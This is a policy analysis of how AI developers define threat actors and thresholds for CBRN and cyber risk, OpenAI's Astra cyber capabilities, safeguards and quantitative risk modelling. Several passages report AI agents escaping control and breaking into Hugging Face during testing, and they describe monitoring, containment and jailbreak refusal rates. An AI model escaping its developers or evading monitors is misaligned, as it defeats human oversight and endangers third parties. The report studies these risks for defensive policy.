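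Zhang collected every description of a threat actor in the CBRN and cyber parts of twelve developers' policies, as they stood on 21 April 2026. The most detailed came from Magic, a start-up that builds coding models. Its 2024 policy describes a talented computer science undergraduate who, after three months and $1 million of computing power, has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. That description is specific enough to test against and to dispute. For instance, $1 million is a lot for a student, since it is RAND's upper budget for a cybercrime syndicate.

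Amazon and G42, an Emirati company, described attackers by their level of education or experience, while other policies used only labels such as "terrorists". Four developers (Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI) named no actor in either field. None of the passages that Zhang quotes uses the word "criminal", although extortionists already use AI in their attacks.

The table compares the thresholds of five large companies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between February and July 2026, so each company's first entry gives the date of the wording. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft follow the policies as Zhang and the Frontier Model Forum recorded them in early 2026, and may not reflect later revisions.

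| Company and level | Domain | Actor named | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 (April 2026) | Chemical and biological | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Help them make a known weapon |
| Anthropic, CB-2 (actor from April 2026, threshold from May) | Chemical and biological | For example, moderately resourced teams with expert support | Replace the rare experts needed for a new weapon |
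| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Chemical and biological | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Give them meaningful help with a known threat |
| OpenAI, Critical | Chemical and biological | An expert, or nobody | Let an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do the whole job through connected equipment |
| OpenAI, High | Cyber | None | Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws |
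| OpenAI, Critical | Cyber | None | Exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack from a single broad instruction |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | CBRN | Actors with low to medium resources | Provide uplift (Zhang quotes no exact threshold) |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber | None in the threshold | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
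| Meta (April 2026) | CBRN | Small cells with low or moderate skill; well-resourced groups with high skill | Zhang quotes only the actors |
| Meta | Cyber | None; expert teams serve as a yardstick | Find what would take expert teams a month or more, much faster or more cheaply |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | CBRN | Medium-skilled people with a science education; experts with a doctorate | Increase their ability (Zhang quotes no exact threshold) |
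| Microsoft, High | Cyber | People with low to medium skill | Give meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
| Microsoft, Critical | Cyber | People with low skill, or well-resourced experts | Help the first group exploit major flaws, or let the second carry out new strategies against well-defended targets |

Anthropic revised its threshold for new weapons in May 2026, a month after Zhang's survey, so the April description of the CB-2 actor may be out of date.

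Companies also use different labels for the same person. Anthropic describes someone with a science degree and no laboratory practice as having a "basic" background, while Microsoft calls them "medium-skilled". If both companies reported that their models gave little help to low-skilled actors, they could have tested people with different levels of skill.

Most companies' CBRN entries mainly cover chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that the need for fissile material and specialised equipment is a major physical barrier. These are sensible reasons for a company to give nuclear weapons less attention, but they also mean that governments have to do most of the work on nuclear threats.

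### The pattern in cyber thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum compared six member companies' cyber thresholds in January 2026 and found that they centred on whether a model can help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and whether it can carry out a whole attack without human intervention. Nearly every company also treated the discovery of zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) as a major step up in danger.

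The policies seldom address highly skilled, well-resourced groups. Microsoft's Critical level is an exception, since it covers a well-resourced expert who gains new ways to attack well-defended targets. Of the six policies, Meta's earlier one came closest to describing a criminal business, with a threshold for widespread economic damage from fraud and scams.

The autonomy threshold covers some of this gap. A model that can break into a hardened system after one instruction would help a spy agency as well as a beginner, so a company that guards against such a model guards against both. The gap remains for less autonomous models. A model might still need an expert to choose targets and correct its mistakes, but let that expert attack five times as many organisations. It would not clearly cross a threshold based on beginners or on full autonomy, though it might reach OpenAI's High level, which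 is about removing bottlenecks to scaling attacks.

Nobody has defined how much help is "significant" either. The Forum also leaves open whether companies should worry more about a small gain for many novices or a large gain for one attacker. Both could cause the same total harm, but a company that tests one person at a time would notice only the large gain.

### How Astra reached Critical

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at its Critical level for cyber capability, after a year of rapid progress. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reported that OpenAI's models raised their scores on a set of hacking exercises from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. It also said that the company would plan as though each new model could reach High, the level below Critical. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High.

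On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. The company paused internal work on the model where that work did not yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that the model did meet the Critical level.

The evidence came from automated tests and expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. These flaws were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. On that test, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In the expert assessments, it found unknown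 flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and combined them into working attacks.

This is strong evidence that Astra can do the work of skilled attackers on difficult software. The published examples show less clearly that it can do so in "many" critical systems, as the threshold requires, because they cover only one browser and one operating system, and no power station or bank. But that browser and operating system are on millions of computers, so the uncertainty is a weak reason to wait. OpenAI's policy is also to treat a model as over a threshold when it can't rule that out.

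The Critical threshold doesn't mention a human attacker, so OpenAI can't tell from the designation alone whom to stop. The company therefore named two routes to severe harm: malicious people could use its model Astra, or the model could take harmful actions that nobody authorised. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied Astra's release on 3 September. OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access for advanced cyber work, and planned to extend that access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

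### The rewrite of OpenAI's framework

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wanted a broader approach that covered training as well as release and combined monitoring, alignment and security. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite already under way.

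OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by early December 2026, so the April 2025 version remains the public standard, though the company's practice has since changed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to employee use and again before public release. The company now also prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Outsiders can't yet compare these changes with a revised set of thresholds.

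The old framework was written when the main danger seemed to come after release, but in the Hugging Face breach the agents did their damage during internal testing. A revised framework would be more useful if it listed the actors to guard against at each stage, since a model in training has no public users but can still act by itself or be misused by an insider.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that all leading developers adopt shared thresholds based on how intelligent a model is compared with people. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor the model. The company suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the nearest thing to an IQ score. It acknowledged that such scores don't guarantee that people can control a model.

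This proposal suits loss of control better than misuse. How much a model helps an attacker depends on what that attacker lacks, and even a model of ordinary intelligence could supply a missing laboratory skill. Developers would therefore also need thresholds for novices and other human attackers.

### What the laws require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. It covers the same four risks as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, including cyber offence and loss of control. Developers who follow the code should write scenarios for each risk and state which threat actors their security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outside attackers.

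That framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet the code and California's law, defines the cyber and CBRN risks as a model's potential to significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increase the harm they could do. The first effect applies to novices, but the second also applies to experts and states, so a developer who tested a model's effect only on novices would miss part of the definition.

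California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk using three scenarios. Only one, expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, is mainly about human attackers, and the law puts no condition on who receives that help. In the other two, a model acts without meaningful human oversight or escapes control. The law therefore describes autonomous agents more closely than it describes any human attacker. New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same definition.

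All three sets of rules leave important choices to the developer. Zhang observes that governments have so far mostly required transparency about misuse risks and left the technical measures to companies. The rules can still make public documents more precise. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework names no actor at its High level for cyber capability, but the matching tier in the governance framework refers to uplift to "small organizations", which would include a five-person extortion gang but not a lone beginner or a state.

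### Designing a test for a particular actor

Once a developer has named an actor, most of the test follows from that choice. The table gives illustrative designs.

| Actor | Participants | Time and budget | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice seeking a biological weapon | People with a science degree and no laboratory practice, working on harmless organisms | Several months; up to $50,000 | Commercial chatbots and basic equipment |
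| Extortion gang | Small teams of programmers with some hacking experience | Several weeks; up to $1 million | AI agents, common hacking software and a practice network with defenders |
| State programme | Teams of specialists | A year or more; at least several million dollars | A model without safeguards, further training and professional facilities |
| Autonomous agent | No human attackers | Many runs, as long as the real job | The same passwords and permissions as in real use |

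Each test of human attackers needs a comparison group with the same people, time and tools but without the model. The developer may also have to run the test more than once. The Frontier Model Forum says developers often test a model before adding safeguards, after adding them, and again close to release. The first test measures how much the model could help an attacker, and the second measures how much of that help the attacker could get despite the safeguards.

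The number of attempts an evaluation should allow depends on the actor. Evaluators often report "pass@k", the chance that a model succeeds at least once in k attempts. Zhang asks whether pass@5 or pass@100 better reflects what a given attacker can sustain. If a model has an independent 3% chance of succeeding at each attempt, its pass@5 is about 14% and its pass@100 is about 95%. An attacker who searches a private copy of some software can fail 100 times and keep going. Someone attacking a live hospital network may alert its staff on the second attempt, so even five attempts could be too many to assume.

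Zhang cites RAND work which found that slight changes in trial participants' expertise or resources can have large, unexpected effects on the results. A company can't run a separate year-long trial for every actor and every model, so it would make sense to run cheap automated tests for all of them and save human trials for actors where the results could change a decision about release.

### Matching safeguards to actors

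Refusals and monitoring work best against novices, who often have to ask for help openly and may need it for weeks. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get past its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt were independent, a person who tried five times would succeed at least once about 36% of the time with Astra and 93% with Sol. Real attempts aren't independent, but the example shows why a company should also watch for accounts that keep trying. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers high-risk and looks for abuse across several conversations.

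Monitoring becomes expensive when malicious users are rare, because most of the users it flags can be innocent. Suppose 100 of a million users are malicious, and a filter flags 90% of them but also 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 malicious users and about 1,000 innocent ones, so about eleven in twelve flagged users would be innocent. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Human review would reduce wrongful account closures, but it takes staff and time.

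Identity checks and restricted access are more useful when the user is skilled. A professional criminal and a hospital's security consultant might both ask a model to look for the same flaw, and the company can't tell from the request alone which of them is asking, so it needs to know who the user is and what systems they have permission to test. Daybreak Blue serves this purpose by giving defenders abilities that are not available in the public version. But a gang could steal a verified user's password or bribe an employee, so the company still has to monitor verified accounts.

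Defending against states requires strong protection of model weights. OpenAI lists encryption, approval by several people and detailed logs among its measures. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post about the April 2025 version, criticised the company for not discussing which threats and actors it planned to withstand. That criticism matters because the same measures could stop a criminal gang but fail against a leading intelligence service. Companies could name the level of attacker they prepare for without revealing how their defences work.

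An autonomous agent requires containment and a reliable way to stop it. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the test environment. The company relies on these barriers most during training, when it knows least about how a new model will behave. After release, the model needs wider access to be useful, so OpenAI depends more on alignment and monitoring.

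Agent monitoring also has to be fast. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, its system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of flagging worrying activity. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff should pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is a clear improvement on June, when staff received an alert and let the run continue, but an agent can do a lot of damage in an hour. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped.

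A safeguard against one actor can also work against others. Containment also limits what an insider can do with an agent, and weight security keeps both criminals and states from running a stolen copy of the model. But a company that chooses safeguards for only one actor can leave another almost unaffected. Better refusals, for instance, would not stop a state that had stolen the weights and trained the refusals away.

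### What an open-weight release removes

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it gives up most of these safeguards. It can't monitor requests, check identities or close accounts, and users can train away the model's refusals. Protecting the weights from theft becomes pointless. Whoever runs the agent decides how to contain it, including people who would prefer it to have no limits.

The developer of an open-weight model also can't limit it to one kind of user. A company can offer the public a restricted version of a closed model and give verified specialists a less restricted one, but everyone who downloads an open-weight model, from students to state laboratories, gets the same abilities. Anyone modelling threats from such a release therefore has to consider all of these users, and assume that a skilled group will share a modified version with novices.

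A developer can still try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, though a capable group may be able to put it back. Other parties can make the later steps of an attack harder, for example by screening DNA orders or fixing software flaws before the release. The developer can also decide not to publish the weights. Zhang reports that governments recognise restricting the release of weights as one of the strongest possible safeguards but have no clear procedure for deciding when to use it.

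Developers have good reasons to publish weights, since outside researchers can then inspect the model and defenders can run it without sharing confidential data. But the decision to publish needs more certainty than current tests provide. Zhang quotes machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If a closed model proves more dangerous than its tests suggested, the developer can restrict it the same day, but a published model stays in circulation.

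Yet open-weight developers, which have the most reason to describe their attackers in advance, have often published less about them than other companies. Zhang found that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had largely not disclosed which threat actors they considered. They may do this work privately, but outsiders can't tell whether a model's tests covered extortion gangs, terrorist cells or no specific type of attacker.

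## How far can these risks be put into numbers?

Analysts can put a number on most of these risks, but only the estimates for criminal groups draw on much data. Estimates for the other actors mainly reflect what experts believe.

### From steps to a probability

The method comes from nuclear engineering. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that broke a reactor accident into smaller failures, gave each one a probability and combined them into a probability of disaster. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method works when engineers can list in advance how a system may fail, which is much harder for a general-purpose AI model.

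To apply the method to a threat model, the analyst first estimates the actor's chance of completing each step without AI, given success at the earlier steps. Experts then estimate how an AI model of a stated ability would change each figure, giving a range as well as a best guess. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value from each range and multiplies the values together, then repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the final estimate is.

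An expert who gives a high figure for one step may well give high figures for the others, and the draws have to allow for this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one expert thinks an AI model would give the hospital extortion gang a 10% chance of success at each of two steps, and another thinks 50%. Averaging their figures at each step gives 30%, or 9% for both steps. Multiplying each expert's own figures first gives 1% and 25%, which average 13%. The second method is better, and it also shows that the experts' estimates for both steps together differ by a factor of 25.

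Righetti used a simulation of this kind for lone attackers. He puts the yearly chance that one of them causes an epidemic at 0.15%. In his main AI scenario, the share of people with a science degree who could make a flu virus rises from 1% to 11%, and AI also helps them plan an attack. The number of capable people then rises elevenfold, but the yearly risk rises only sevenfold, to about 1%. This is partly because most of the newly capable people are less likely to attempt an attack than biologists with doctorates.

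His model also shows how the inputs interact. If only the laboratory success rate of science graduates rises to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If only their rate of attempts rises, to one in a million, expected deaths stay below 33,000. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000.

### SaferAI's cyber models

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine such models for cyberattacks. SaferAI, a research organisation, led the project. The researchers took their actors from RAND's five levels of operational capacity and paired them with types of target, such as data-rich businesses or critical infrastructure. They then added a method of attack and dropped unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists sabotaging infrastructure. The nine scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading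 state.

Much like the expected-harm formula, each model estimates a yearly loss in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. An attempt succeeds only if the attacker completes every necessary tactic from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. For the baseline without AI, the researchers used figures from police forces, government agencies, security companies and the press. A specialist reviewed each model.

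The researchers linked AI to these factors through two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking exercises, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The experts looked at the hardest task a hypothetical AI model could solve, and judged how well an attacker with unrestricted use of that model would do at each step. They had no formula for converting a score into a probability.

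This takes a lot of expert time, because a single scenario can require 50 estimates. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware against small companies, then discussed their differences and revised their figures. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five invented experts, and a human specialist checked its figures.

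Claude also made estimates for the ransomware scenario, so the researchers could compare them with the human experts' estimates. Its probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times Claude's. The other eight risk models may therefore considerably understate the effect of AI.

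With the best AI of October 2025, estimated losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most for amateur phishing, but fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. Claude's explanation for the fall was that AI tools would hinder these attackers. But the fall may be an artefact of the method, because Claude also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, and cutting off the extreme values lowers the average even if AI has no effect.

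No single factor contributed most to the risk in every scenario. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, but any of the other three factors could matter a lot in one scenario and little in another. In the models, AI also did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. This variation is a reason to model actors separately, though some of it could be noise in Claude's answers. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

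The figures are also out of date. The best scores the researchers used, from October 2025, were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. They also estimated significantly higher losses for a future model that could solve even the hardest tasks they used. Those estimates are probably a better guide to what an attacker could do with unrestricted use of the strongest models of late 2026.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contains a newer model of cyber harm. It assumes that AI gives defenders no help, which tends to overstate the damage. But it also assumes that AI adds attacks in proportion to the existing number. If agents can attack on their own, the number of attacks may depend on what AI can do rather than on how many criminals there are, so the model could understate the damage. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out.

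### Forecasts of an epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records. The institute asked them to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how various AI abilities would change that chance.

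| Condition | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a flu virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

OpenAI's o3 model matched the virologists when the institute and SecureBio tested it in April 2025. Most of those surveyed had thought AI would not do so until after 2030.

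The risk may not have risen to 1.5%, because the experts may have assumed that a model with such a high score would also be very helpful in a laboratory, and the score alone doesn't establish that. In a later survey, which began after o3 had passed the test, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 forecasters about a similar outbreak in 2028. Their median was still 0.3%. It fell to 0.2% after they learned that AI had not clearly helped novices in Active Site's laboratory trial. The comparison is rough because the panels and the definitions of an outbreak differed, but it shows no sign of the fivefold increase that the experts in the first survey predicted.

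Forecasters in the first survey expected AI to take longer to pass the test than it did, while those in the second overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory. The virologists did worst, so knowing the science was evidently not enough to predict how novices would do. Their median forecast was that 40% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks. Experienced forecasters predicted 16%, and the actual figure was 5%.

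The forecasters also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. In the first round of the later survey, the middle half of the forecasts for an outbreak ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The range narrowed considerably after forecasters saw the trial's results and each other's answers. They may have learned something, or they may have been following the group.

### How good are the data for each actor?

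| Actor | What analysts have | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | Many recorded attacks, ransom payments and insurance claims | Failed attacks, and attacks that victims keep quiet |
| Lone actors and terrorists seeking CBRN weapons | A few past cases and some studies with volunteers | Enough attempts to calculate a rate |
| States | Detected hacking campaigns and histories of old weapons programmes | Current programmes and intentions, which are secret |
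| AI agents | Many test runs and a few incidents from 2026 | How often agents cause harm in ordinary use |

Even for crime, good data go out of date quickly, because ransom payments vary widely from year to year and gangs change their methods. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an OECD count of AI incidents and hazards reported in the media, which rose from about 2,700 in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025 and passed 4,600 in just the first eight months of 2026. But the count depends partly on how much journalists cover AI, and it doesn't measure how many attacks people attempted.

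Even past forecasts of CBRN terrorism are hard to check. Righetti mentions a 2005 survey in which experts gave a 50% chance of a CBRN attack within five years. Insurgents in Iraq used chlorine in truck bombs in 2007, so whether such an attack happened depends on whether those bombs count.

Secrecy around states also limited SaferAI's models. In scenarios with state attackers, Murray and colleagues often modelled only the broad stages of an attack because the methods were unknown or too varied.

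Evaluators can run the same AI agent thousands of times, which is an unusual advantage in gathering data. But the results depend heavily on the set-up, as the incidents of 2026 showed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes assessing loss-of-control risk as much more a matter of prediction than an empirical science. Jackson and colleagues add that the standard methods for measuring cyber risk assume human attackers and do not account for an AI system that acts by itself.

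*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a larger survey, asked 272 experts to estimate how severe the harm from 24 AI risks might be over five years. It sorts the answers by type of risk, so a reader can't tell how much of the danger comes from criminal groups and how much from states.

### Events that nobody has imagined

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that the main problem comes before anyone chooses a probability. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined and those that nobody has imagined. An estimate leaves out the third group. People also tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst possible, which the paper calls the "Lucretius problem".

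They start from a simple model that insurers use:

> X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here X(t) is the total loss over a period t, N(t) is the number of catastrophes in that period, and each Z is the loss from one of them. Analysts can't estimate these losses until they know what might go wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the catastrophes on their list have an expected loss of $200 million a year. They then think of ten more, each with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and a loss of $50 billion. Each one adds $50 million a year, so the expected loss rises to $700 million a year.

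Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed stories of possible catastrophes and that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. An agency would combine the estimates, publish them with the story, and repeat the process with a new story. Because the two groups are independent, the writers don't judge the likelihood of their own stories. Carpenter and colleagues argue that the process could also calm exaggerated fears, because a vague danger may look less likely once somebody has to write out every step.

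Their precedent is an American terrorism insurance programme, which mainly asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. Insurers can work out those losses from the people and property they cover in the area. The probability of an attack is much harder to estimate, and underwriters have no special data on it. Publishing detailed stories could also help attackers, so the biological ones would have to be vague or secret. Nobody can know how many stories the writers have missed, however many they produce.

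Still, the proposal addresses a real weakness. All nine of SaferAI's scenarios have human attackers, because the project covered only misuse. Seven months after the paper appeared, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which none of the nine models covered. Researchers had already imagined agents escaping their developers' control, but such a scenario is of little use to a decision-maker if nobody connects it to an estimate.

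### Do the numbers mislead?

One argument against these numbers is that people remember the figure and forget the range. Small changes in a question can also change the answer greatly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median forecast date moved by more than 69 years when surveys asked about the automation of labour instead of about machines that match people in most professions. Experts have no track record on events that have never happened, so nobody can tell whose guesses deserve more weight.

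Supporters of quantifying these risks reply that every decision implies an estimate, whether or not anyone writes it down. Suppose a company rejects a safeguard that costs $10 million a year and might prevent a $100 billion disaster. If the company counts harm to others as fully as its own costs, it must think the safeguard reduces the yearly chance of disaster by less than 1 in 10,000. Murray and colleagues defend publishing their uncertain estimates by arguing that specific numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree.

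Numerical risk estimates can help people compare options or find the assumption that matters most, but they are much less useful when a regulator wants a precise limit. If a law allowed an AI model only when the yearly risk of an epidemic from a lone attacker was below 0.5%, Righetti's estimate could not show whether a model met that limit, because his 90% range for the main AI scenario runs from 0.15% to about 13%. The EU's code of practice already asks developers for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues find no agreement on what that is. They describe one method that places risks in broad bands and records the assumptions behind each, which seems a sensible compromise while evidence is so limited.

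Mistakes in forecasts are also far easier to correct for some actors than for others. If the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic stayed at 0.3%, there would be about a 94% chance of none in 20 years. At 1.5%, the chance would still be 74%, so two decades without an epidemic would do little to show which forecast was better. Estimates of ransomware losses are much easier to check. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* recommends replacing its own baseline assumptions with data from victim surveys, breach records and insurance claims, which could reveal a badly wrong forecast within a year or two.
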